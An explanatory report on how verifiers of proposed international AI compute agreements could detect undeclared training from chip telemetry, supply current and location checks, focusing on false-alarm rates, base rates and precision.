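# Missed Violations and False Alarms in Monitoring AI Agreements

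## Missed violations, false alarms and base rates

Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit the development of the most capable AI systems. Any such agreement needs a verifier, the party that checks whether others comply. The verifier usually monitors the specialised chips of an operator, the company or state that runs them. It rarely sees the computation itself, so it relies on traces, such as the current a chip draws or the electricity a building uses, and must decide how suspicious a trace has to look before it raises an alarm. A stricter standard reduces false alarms, which are alarms over operators who have kept the rules, but it lets more violations through. Under a lax standard, false alarms can outnumber correct ones many times over, because violations are probably rare and lawful computing is plentiful.

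### What an agreement would limit

Most proposals that name a limit state it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a figure. One would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a thousand of them would reach the lowest limit in about a month and the highest in about 80 years.

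The 10^24 limit comes from a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which the United States and China lead a coalition. Under the draft, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would stay legal but monitored, and monitoring would cover clusters as small as 16 H100s.

An operator could break such a rule in a data centre that the verifier knows about or in one that it does not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job in the same way. The verifier checks declared work, which is the computing that an operator has told it about in advance, to see whether the declaration matches what the chips did and accounts for all of their time. It also searches for data centres and chips that nobody declared. The verifier can clamp a sensor to a power cable in a known data centre,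 but a search for unknown ones starts from satellite images or electricity records and also picks up every factory that looks like a data centre from the outside.

### Talks and an incident channel, as of December 2026

No international AI agreement yet provides for monitoring of this kind, and the two leading AI powers are still at the stage of talks. Presidents Trump and Xi ended a Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). They did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the dialogue should include an exchange of practices for testing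 advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the speech and added that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes (2026) pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*.

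The presidents met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Trump argued that rules might slow innovation, and Xi wanted humans to keep control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that both had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI. It also reported that the next meeting would be in Miami in mid-December. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

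An incident channel of this sort depends on each government reporting trouble with its own models, so it has no sensor and no alarm threshold. Work on monitoring is still preparation for an agreement that may not come, and researchers differ somewhat on how far along it is. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues cautioned that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies involved. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, likewise found that some mechanisms were more mature than others and that they needed testing. The think tank IFP has urged Washington to use the dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

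### Training and inference on the same chips

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are a very large set of numbers. In each step of training, the chips run a batch of data through the network, measure the error in the output, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjust the weights slightly. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. Data passes forward through the network, and the weights stay fixed. Both training and inference consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the same hardware is good at both. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran training and inference on a single Nvidia H200, sometimes at the same time.

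A verifier can infer almost nothing about compliance from the presence of AI chips. An operator might use them to serve customers, adapt a model to a client's documents and try out a small experimental network, all within the rules. Even firm evidence of training may not show a violation if the agreement permits small runs, because the violation lies in the run's size or the operator's failure to declare it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that using measurements such as power consumption to tell workloads apart would be hard if a state was determined to hide its activity, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code.

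### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and threshold

A detector gives each recording a score, and a higher score means the recording is more suspicious. The recording is usually a window, a stretch of a few seconds to a few minutes that the detector scores once. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. The detection rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of real violations that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that raise one.

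Kimpson's procedure shows how a verifier might set a threshold. He recorded the chip doing declared work, cut the recording into five-second windows, and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of those windows exceeded. He then measured the false-alarm rate on recordings from a different day. For inference, it was 0.6% of windows instead of the 5% he had aimed for, because the chip's idle periods had scored unusually high on the calibration day and raised the threshold. The error happened to favour the operator. With a quieter calibration day, the threshold would have been lower. A verifier who reports the target rate instead of the measured one can therefore overstate or understate the false-alarm rate.

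An alarm in this sense is a reason to investigate further. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which triggers an investigation and may turn out to have a legitimate cause, such as an honest mistake in the declaration. Governments decide separately whether to make an accusation, meaning a political charge that a party has violated the agreement.

Lowering the threshold generally raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and never lowers either. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. It runs from the corner where nothing raises an alarm to the opposite corner where everything does. A detector that guesses at random traces the straight diagonal between them. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at first because, as the threshold falls, it catches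 most violations before it flags much lawful work. Changing the threshold only moves the verifier along the curve, so getting a better curve requires a better detector or a more informative signal.

The area under the curve, a common summary of a detector's performance, is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant case, so 0.5 is worthless and 1 is perfect. Kimpson's detector reached 0.994 for the disguised training run that most resembled lawful inference. Even so, a threshold low enough to catch every window of that run would also have flagged 0.6% of the lawful inference windows. A verifier that can tolerate very few false alarms works at the extreme left edge of the curve, and the area is a poor measure of the detector's performance there.

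Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, two statisticians, gave the standard answer in 1933 to the question of what the best detector looks like. Fix the highest false-alarm rate that is acceptable, they proposed, and among all detectors that respect it choose the one with the highest detection rate. They proved that this detector ranks signals by their likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable a signal *x* is under violation than under compliance:

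$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{violation})}{p(x \mid \text{compliance})}$$

Adding a signal to the list of those that raise an alarm increases the false-alarm rate by the signal's probability under compliance, and the detection rate by its probability under violation. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first. To get the highest detection rate within the permitted false-alarm rate, the monitor adds the signals with the highest likelihood ratios first and stops when the false-alarm rate reaches the limit. The likelihood ratio at that point is the threshold.

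For AI agreements, the numerator is hard to estimate. A verifier can learn what compliant work looks like by recording it, but what a violation looks like depends on the operator, who may disguise it in ways nobody has seen. Kimpson's main detector doesn't use the numerator. It is trained only on declared work and flags whatever looks unlike it. This keeps Neyman and Pearson's first step, fixing the false-alarm rate, but loses their guarantee that no other detector would catch more violations at that rate. Their method also doesn't specify how high the rate should be, which depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does.

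### How many alarms are real

Neither rate answers the question a verifier faces once an alarm has gone off, which is how likely it is that the operator has broken the agreement. The share of alarms that are real violations is the precision, and it depends on the base rate, the share of monitored cases that are violations before anyone looks at a signal. Write *π* for the base rate, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. Out of all monitored cases, a fraction *πD* are violations that raise an alarm and a fraction (1 − *π*)*F* are compliant cases that raise one, so

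$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose a verifier monitors about 190 facilities for a year, or roughly 10,000 facility-weeks, and violations occur in 10 of those facility-weeks. If the detector catches 95% of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 1% per facility-week, it will raise about 9.5 true alarms. It will also raise false alarms in 1% of the 9,990 compliant facility-weeks, or about 100, so about 9% of all alarms will be real.

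People often expect an answer near 95%, because they read the detection rate as though it were the precision. A perfect detection rate would hardly help here, since ten true alarms among 110 is still 9%. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| False-alarm rate per facility-week | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 90% |

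Detection stays at 95% in the table even as false alarms fall, which would require a better detector. A verifier who only raised the threshold would miss more violations. If a tenfold cut in false alarms lowered detection to 60%, precision would rise to 38%, but four of the ten violations would go undetected.

The same arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of violation by its likelihood ratio, *D*/*F*, which is 95 here. This raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:10.5. The increase is large, but a violation is still unlikely, so one alarm is a poor basis for an accusation. A second alarm from an independent source would multiply the odds by 95 again and bring the probability to about 90%. That result depends on the alarms being independent, and two sensors on the same chip may not be, because an unusual but lawful job that trips one may well trip the other.

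A week without an alarm is also evidence that no violation occurred. In the example, only about 1 in 20,000 of these weeks conceals a violation, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all weeks. But this assumes a detection rate of 95%. If a disguise lowers the true rate to about 50%, the figure for weeks without an alarm is closer to 1 in 2,000, and the verifier cannot tell from its records that the rate has dropped.

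### Lawful activity and the number of false alarms

The expected number of false alarms is the amount of lawful activity multiplied by the false-alarm rate, so it barely changes when rare violations become even rarer. If the 10,000 facility-weeks contained one violation instead of ten, expected false alarms would rise from 99.9 to 100.0. Precision would drop from 9% to about 1% because there would be far fewer true alarms. Nobody knows the base rate of violations for an agreement that does not exist, but a verifier can estimate the number of false alarms by counting lawful facilities and measuring how often they set off the monitor.

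The number of false alarms depends heavily on how small a facility the agreement covers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drawing more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 drawing more than 0.1 megawatts. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per facility per year, the larger facilities would produce between 3 and 13 false alarms a year and the wider group between 100 and 300. These estimates include only buildings that someone has labelled as data centres. A search based on steady electricity use would also pick up smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States alone.

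The variety of lawful work tested matters as well as the amount, because a single false-alarm rate averages over different kinds of work. Besides his main detector, Kimpson tested a classifier that had learned from labelled examples of training and other work. It raised three alarms in just under half an hour of lawful inference and none in more than eight hours of idling, or about one alarm every three hours overall. During inference alone, the rate was 6.3 an hour, nearly twenty times the overall rate.

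A small share of unusual work can cause a large share of the false alarms. Suppose 99% of lawful computing has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and the remaining 1%, perhaps a new kind of scientific simulation, sets off the monitor half the time. The overall rate is still about 1%, but half of all false alarms come from the few operators who run that one type of job. Those operators would face repeated inspections for reasons unrelated to compliance.

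### From windows to years

Published tests mostly report rates per window, but even a low false-alarm rate per window can produce many false alarms over a year. A year contains about 6.3 million five-second windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would flag about 63,000 windows a year on a single chip, and a rate of 0.1% would flag about 6,300. If windows were independent, a verifier who wanted at most a 1% chance of any false flag on a chip in a year would need a rate of about 1.6 in a billion per window. A test on a few thousand windows could not establish a rate that low.

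Windows are not independent, however, because a chip tends to do in the next five seconds what it did in the last five. Monitors can use this by waiting for several flags close together before raising an alarm. Kimpson's monitor scored overlapping windows a second apart and raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. His classifier flagged up to 1.5% of inference windows. If those flags had fallen at random, they would have triggered an alarm less than once in eight hours, but they triggered three in half an hour. Lawful work that looks suspicious keeps looking suspicious for a while, and the overlap between windows adds to the clustering. Scaling the rate per window therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of alarms per hour, which requires running the monitor for a long time and counting them.

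If a monitor raises no alarms in a test of length *T*, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true alarm rate is about 3/*T*. Kimpson's main detector raised no false alarms on inference, but the test covered only 0.475 hours, so the upper bound is 6.3 alarms an hour, or about 55,000 a year for one chip serving requests continuously. To show that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per chip per year, a verifier would need around three chip-years without a false alarm. A thousand chips could supply that in little more than a day, but the result would apply only to the kinds of work they ran that day.

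Detection rates also change with the unit, in the verifier's favour. Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses of thousands of chips over several months, and a violation that long gives the monitor millions of chances to detect it. If detections were independent across windows, a detector that caught just 10% of violating windows would almost certainly catch at least one in a set of a hundred. The verifier could then set a high threshold for each window and still expect to find the violation. The calculation fails when the misses share a cause. An operator whose disguise works in one window will probably keep using it, in which case the extra windows add very little chance of detection.

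## Chip telemetry: detecting training from one-second readings

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's GPUs have built-in counters for measurements such as power draw and temperature. Software on the host machine can read these counters without slowing the chip or exposing a model's weights or data, so they are among the least burdensome signals a verifier could use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether the readings are enough to tell training from other work. They read nine counters once a second: how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in each direction between the chip and its host.

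The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the researchers disguised 421 of those as something else. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 included cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, physics simulation and idling.

The classifier tests for training of any size, including small or declared runs that an agreement may permit. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculations below assume the operator has declared no training, so any training is a violation.

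### How the classifier decides

The classifier scores 30-second windows of readings. For each window, it computes 166 numbers, including the average and spread of each counter, how closely a reading resembles the one a few seconds earlier, and whether power rises and falls at regular intervals. Timing matters because training repeats the same steps on every batch. Average levels can mislead. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 deliberately awkward configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them, this ratio fell within the range typical of training.

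A random forest turns the 166 numbers into a probability. Each of its 400 decision trees is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The answers place a new window in a small group of similar labelled windows, and the tree's estimate is the share of that group that came from training runs. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the labelled windows, so their mistakes partly cancel when the forest averages the 400 estimates. The version meant for deployment uses two forests in sequence. One separates AI from other computing, and the other separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, which differ from chip to chip.

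The monitor flags a window when the probability exceeds a threshold, which a verifier can change without rebuilding the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would set the threshold low and accept more false flags, while a cloud company would set it high to avoid troubling its customers.

Rahman and Tajdari weighted their examples so that training and non-training counted equally. Even if the scores are well calibrated, a score of 0.9 therefore means a 90% probability of training only where half of all windows are training. Where one window in 1,000 is training, the same score means a probability below 1% (odds of about 1 to 111). The score would have to reach 0.999 before training was as likely as not.

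### Precision outside the test set

The classifier flagged 98.9% of the 30-second training windows in held-out runs (its detection rate) and 3.06% of the other windows (its false-alarm rate). Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 97.4%, but that figure depends on training being common in the test set. About 62% of the runs were training, and the three rates together imply that about 54% of the windows were.

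The table uses the precision formula from the previous section to apply the same two error rates to other mixtures. It also applies them to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each scored every 30 seconds, for a total of 288 million windows a day.

| Share of windows that are training | Correct flags per day | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (as in the test) | 153 million | 4.1 million | 97% |
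| 10% | 28 million | 7.9 million | 78% |
| 1% | 2.8 million | 8.7 million | 25% |
| 0.1% | 285,000 | 8.8 million | 3% |

If one window in 1,000 is a training window, about 31 flags are false for every correct one. If the cluster did no training, there would still be 8.8 million false flags a day, or 88 per GPU.

Raising the threshold would help, but the test is too small to show how much. If one window in 1,000 contained training, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about thirtyfold, to 0.1% per window, with no loss of detection, for half the flags to be correct. There would still be nearly 290,000 false flags a day. Even if a higher threshold flagged none of the roughly 12,300 test windows without training, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 0.024% per window, or up to 70,000 false flags a day on this cluster. The true uncertainty is larger, because neighbouring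 windows overlapped by half and all of them came from fewer than 540 runs.

### What pooling can repair

A verifier would judge each chip on many windows together. An hour contains 120 windows, and if the 3.06% error struck at random, a chip doing lawful work would get three or four flags an hour, while a training chip would get about 119. An alarm threshold of 60 flags an hour would separate the two almost perfectly, and the 8.8 million false flags would cause practically no false alarms.

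The same 3.06% could also come from a few kinds of lawful work that look like training in every window. In that case, pooling over time would not correct the errors. If that work made up 3.06% of the cluster's computing, about 3,060 of the 100,000 chips would be over the limit at any moment, however long the verifier waited.

The evidence on which case is closer to the truth is mixed. Kimpson's false flags on supply current came in clusters, which suggests pooling would help less. But Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on new undisguised runs when the classifier has examples from every GPU model. None of the non-training runs were disguised, so this is hard to reconcile with the 3.06% false-alarm rate unless the 100% refers to whole runs and the 3.06% to single windows. If so, pooling over a run removed every error, at least for familiar kinds of work. When they left out one kind of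 undisguised work at a time from training and tested an early version of the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

Real data centres run a much wider range of work than the 40 inference jobs and fewer than 20 non-AI jobs in the test. Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference servers that handle many users at once, which do a large part of the work on commercial AI clusters. The false-alarm rate on that work could be well above or below 3%, and it would be the overall rate on a cluster that ran nothing else.

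The verifier can also pool readings across chips. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so the verifier can ignore isolated flags and raise an alarm only when, say, 1,000 connected chips look like training for a whole day. The number of false alarms then depends on the number of lawful jobs rather than the number of windows. Suppose the cluster runs 100 lawful jobs at a time, each on 1,000 chips for a week, or about 5,200 jobs a year. If 3% of them resembled training throughout, the verifier would face about 160 false alarms a year. It could investigate that many, perhaps by checking them against the operator's declarations, but more data from the same counters would not eliminate them. The rule would also miss smaller violations, even though the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

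### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed ways to disguise training from the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on the results. They ended with 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had examples of a family, it detected that family every time, but a verifier cannot count on having examples of what a determined operator will try. In a more useful test, they trained the classifier on all but one family and measured how well it detected the one left out.

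The classifier detected unfamiliar disguises at an average rate of 95.2% when the attacker designed them without inside knowledge of the classifier. In the last round, the attacker could examine the classifier's inner workings, and the existing classifier's detection rate fell as low as 6%. After retraining on other disguises, including others from that round, the classifier detected the two families of disguises designed with this inside knowledge at average rates of 43% and 87%. The lowest average among the other 18 families was 59%.

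A detection rate of 43% per window is still 14 times the false-alarm rate. Over an hour, the disguised run would collect about 51 flags, against three or four for average lawful work, so pooling the hour's windows could still expose it. At a 6% detection rate, it would collect about seven, and so would a lawful job that looked only slightly more suspicious than average. Retraining helps only if the verifier learns what it has missed, and it gets no labelled example from a disguise that succeeds.

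Detection worked much better on machines with several GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari tried four families of disguise on machines with up to eight data-centre GPUs and detected 99.6% to 100% of the training, even when the classifier had not been trained on that family. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging data, which leaves extra traces in the readings. This helps the verifier because any run large enough to break a compute limit would need many chips. But frontier training runs use thousands of GPUs, while these tests used at most eight in one machine and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect large multi-machine runs to remain distinctive but have not tested any.

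Rahman and Tajdari conclude that hiding a frontier-scale run would be uneconomic because of the energy training requires, though they leave the performance penalty of the most effective disguises to future work. Working backwards through the network takes about twice as much computation as passing data forwards, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as inference on it. The operator can spread that energy out or train less, but cannot avoid it. This energy requirement limits how much training an operator can do with a given supply of electricity. A particular window of readings may still not look suspicious, because a chip working hard at inference can also draw a lot of power.

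### Counters under the operator's control

These results all assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a customer renting its chips, because the company controls the host machine. Under an international agreement, the operator owns the machine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host can reset, suppress or forge a GPU's counters. An operator who forged them could lower the chance of detection as far as it liked. Honest operators would still trigger false alarms at the usual rate, so nearly all alarms would be false.

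Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a working system would need. The monitor must read the counters through a path that the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign the readings with a key held in hardware and tie them to a fresh request from the verifier, so that nobody can substitute an old recording of lawful work. The machine must also prove that it is running the real monitoring software, not a copy that labels everything as inference. These protections are not ready; *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that put on-chip mechanisms at low technological readiness and noted that no functional prototypes existed.

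An independent meter can partly check the GPU's power readings. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the power at the wall with the power the GPU reported. Across 13 ordinary workloads, each extra watt reported by the GPU corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall, with a typical error of 38 watts. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguised runs, and the GPU's counters did not show this extra load. A verifier could also bypass the counters by putting its own current probe on the GPU's power supply, as in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026).

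Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted counters. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. Three of their four tests use calculations that take longer when other work is competing for the processor. In the fourth, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and then, at unpredictable moments, asks for an answer that requires reading it. If the operator has moved the data to the host machine's slower memory to make room for a large model, the answer arrives more than a third of a second late.

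That gap is easy to see in the laboratory, but Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and did not quantify false-alarm or detection rates. A late reply also shows only that the chip or its memory is in use, whether for training or for lawful inference. The memory test suits chips that an operator has declared idle, since it would tie up most of the memory on a working chip. Testing each chip about once a minute would mean about 1,440 tests per chip per day, so even a very low error rate would produce many errors over time.

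### Error rates for location checks

Some proposals would check a chip's location rather than its activity. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the delay puts an upper limit on the distance between them. A signal in optical fibre takes about one millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back. The operator can add delay but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends using the method as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

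The US Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips, with the immediate aim of stopping smuggling. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill. An industry group had called its requirements untested and potentially infeasible, but a congressman said Nvidia had privately told him they could be met, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has developed its own optional location software. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* gives no error rate for it and describes its accuracy only as comparable to that of other internet-based services.

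The most explicit false-alarm figures come from a simulation in *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), which proposes putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and timing its replies through a nearby base station. Rajaraman and colleagues set the time limit so that 0.1% of honest replies would miss it. An earlier scheme would permanently disable a chip after a single miss. Under that rule, 11 of 20 simulated honest chips were disabled within 1,000 checks, close to the 12 or 13 expected at a 0.1% miss rate.

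Under their alternative, the verifier flags a chip only after nine misses in its last 1,000 checks. A single miss pauses the chip at most until it next passes a check. If misses are independent, the probability of a false flag in any 1,000 checks is about one in a million. At that rate, 100,000 chips checked every hour would produce fewer than ten false flags a year. The rule flagged none of the 20 honest chips. When the simulation moved them away from the approved site and relayed their replies, the rule flagged all 20 at 100 kilometres and 14 at 50 kilometres.

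This pooling was done under nearly ideal conditions. The simulated base station served one chip and carried no other traffic, and the honest misses did not cluster. A real base station might serve thousands of chips, and congestion could delay many of their replies at once. The one-in-a-million figure would then no longer apply. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that 20 runs cannot establish an operational false-alarm rate.

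Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured delays over the real internet to check the locations of GPUs. With 30 reference points, they tested a rented GPU in Sofia against a list of false locations and ruled out nine, from New York to Sydney, but not Reykjavik. With 169 reference points, they placed a different GPU within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. They accepted the true location each time, but a handful of measurements, made when nobody was trying to disguise a machine's location, provides little evidence about either error rate.

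A location check also has to establish that the reply came from the right chip. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of a chip's secret key the main security problem, because another chip could then answer in its place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips by small manufacturing differences instead. Among 24 H200s, the weaker of two measurements identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time and the better one did so every time, with a 95% confidence interval extending down to 98.5%. At that lower bound, daily checks on 100,000 legitimate chips would produce 1,500 mismatches a day, and telling 100,000 chips apart is harder than telling 24 apart.

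The base rate of violations may be higher for location checks than for training detection. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Suppose that one chip in 100 had moved more than 300 kilometres, the distance at which the simulated 5G check rejected every relayed reply. A single rejection would then be correct 91% of the time, compared with 25% for a training flag from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier at the same base rate.

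The calculation leaves out smuggled chips that never respond. Avellar and Grunewald note that the check works only once a chip is installed and connected, so a chip in a warehouse or on a ship won't respond whether or not anyone has stolen it. Chips also stop responding when they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 450 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000 would stop responding because they had failed.

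## GPU supply current: two ways to define an alarm

A verifier who does not trust a chip's own counters can measure the current flowing into it. Two studies did this on a single Nvidia H200: Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026) and a study by Kimpson (November 2026). Both used a Rogowski coil, which wraps around a power cable and detects changes in the current without touching the circuit. The operator's software can affect the coil's readings only by changing what the chip does.

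Gargiulo and Kulp built a classifier that recognises training, so an alarm means the chip seems to be training a model. Kimpson's main detector instead recognises the work the operator has declared, so an alarm means the chip seems to be doing something else.

Scher and Thiergart had compared the two approaches in theory in 2024. A verifier builds a training classifier from examples recorded on its own chips, then applies it to another country's chips, where the models, the software and even the chips themselves may be different. The operator can also disguise its training, and Scher and Thiergart thought a determined state might accept a disguise that doubled the time needed. Their alternative gives inspectors temporary access to the operator's code so they can record what each permitted job looks like. To go undetected, a later violation would have to resemble one of those jobs, which is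 harder than not resembling training.

### Recognising training

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 ordinary five-second recordings. They recorded 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, 170 times during inference and 510 times during training. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI jobs, such as sorting and matrix multiplication. The classifier reduces each recording to 30 numbers that describe the shape of the current rather than its size, including how its power spreads across frequencies and how regularly it rises and falls. Two random forests then classify the recording in the same two stages as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier for chip counters.

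On model families it had not been trained on, the classifier put 97% of recordings in the right category, compared with 55% for labeling every recording as training. The 3% error rate, about 30 recordings, is not a false-alarm rate because it can include training that the classifier missed, as well as mix-ups between inference and non-AI work, which a verifier looking for training could ignore.

A verifier could use much simpler recording equipment than Gargiulo and Kulp, who sampled the current about 10 million times a second. Accuracy was still 95% at 38,000 samples a second, less than a hundredth of that rate, because nearly all the power in the signal lies at low frequencies.

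They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When they trained the classifier without examples of the disguise being tested, it still detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. On the four models for which they measured the slowdown, the fourth disguise slowed training by 34% to 69%, so an operator would need 1.5 to 3.3 times as much chip time. They tried this disguise only with low-rank adaptation, a light form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights in a finished model, so the result is weak evidence about training a large model from scratch.

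To catch this disguise, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that detects a brief, deep dip in the current, which typically marks a weight update. Detection rose to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold as low as they could without flagging any ordinary non-training recording that the classifier had already passed, so the rule could not add false alarms on those recordings.

In an appendix, Gargiulo and Kulp report a fairer test, which sets the threshold on some of the ordinary recordings and counts false alarms on the rest. The rule added 0.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate per recording for the classifier trained only on ordinary work, 1.4 points for the version tested on unfamiliar models, and 2.5 points for the version tested on unfamiliar disguises. On a chip monitored around the clock, 2.5 points would mean about 430 more false flags a day. At that rate, if one recording in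 1,000 hid this kind of training and the rule raised detection by 50 points, roughly the most these figures allow, about 50 of the additional flags would be false for every correct one.

### Recognising declared work

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work consisted of idling and running the two stages of inference on a small language model with 168 million parameters. In the first stage, prompt processing, the chip reads the whole request at once. In the second, token generation, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

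The detector is an isolation forest, which measures how easily a window separates from examples of declared work. Each of its 500 trees picks one of 25 measurements and a cut-off at random, splits the examples at that cut-off, and repeats the process on each group. Unusual windows end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones, so a window scores higher the fewer splits it needs on average.

With the threshold at the 95th percentile of declared work, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for every kind of disguise Kimpson tried, including every window of the hidden run that most resembled inference. But he did not adapt the disguises to the detector or try the disguise that had worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier.

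The margin was also thin. The threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score from the hidden run most like inference was 0.658. When Kimpson resampled his calibration recordings to see how much the threshold might vary, it rose as high as 0.641, leaving a gap of 0.017. Windows of declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, so a few scored higher than some windows of hidden training.

The detector flagged 5 of 850 lawful windows across five runs of token generation, and each was the first window of its run. False flags may therefore depend more on how often a chip's software restarts than on how long the chip serves customers. More recordings of start-up might remove these errors.

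### Three flagged windows out of five

Kimpson's continuous monitor used a persistence rule that started an alarm when three windows out of five were flagged and ended it after five unflagged windows in a row.

If windows were independent and the detector flagged each with probability *p*, the probability of at least three flags in five would be

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

A false-alarm rate of 3% per window would become 0.03% per set of five, and a detection rate of 90% would become 99%. But the rule lowers any rate that is already below 50%, including a detection rate, so a disguise that the detector flagged in 30% of windows would trigger an alarm in only 16% of sets. The verifier might then miss a short run, but could still catch a long one because it would have many sets to examine.

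In practice, neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds. A momentary disturbance falls within about five windows, so it can set off the alarm by itself. The overlap makes the rule less effective at preventing false alarms from brief oddities in lawful work, but it also speeds up detection. Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes among declared inference, and the monitor caught all 188 that he scored. The median delay was 3 seconds, close to the shortest possible when an alarm needs three windows a second apart.

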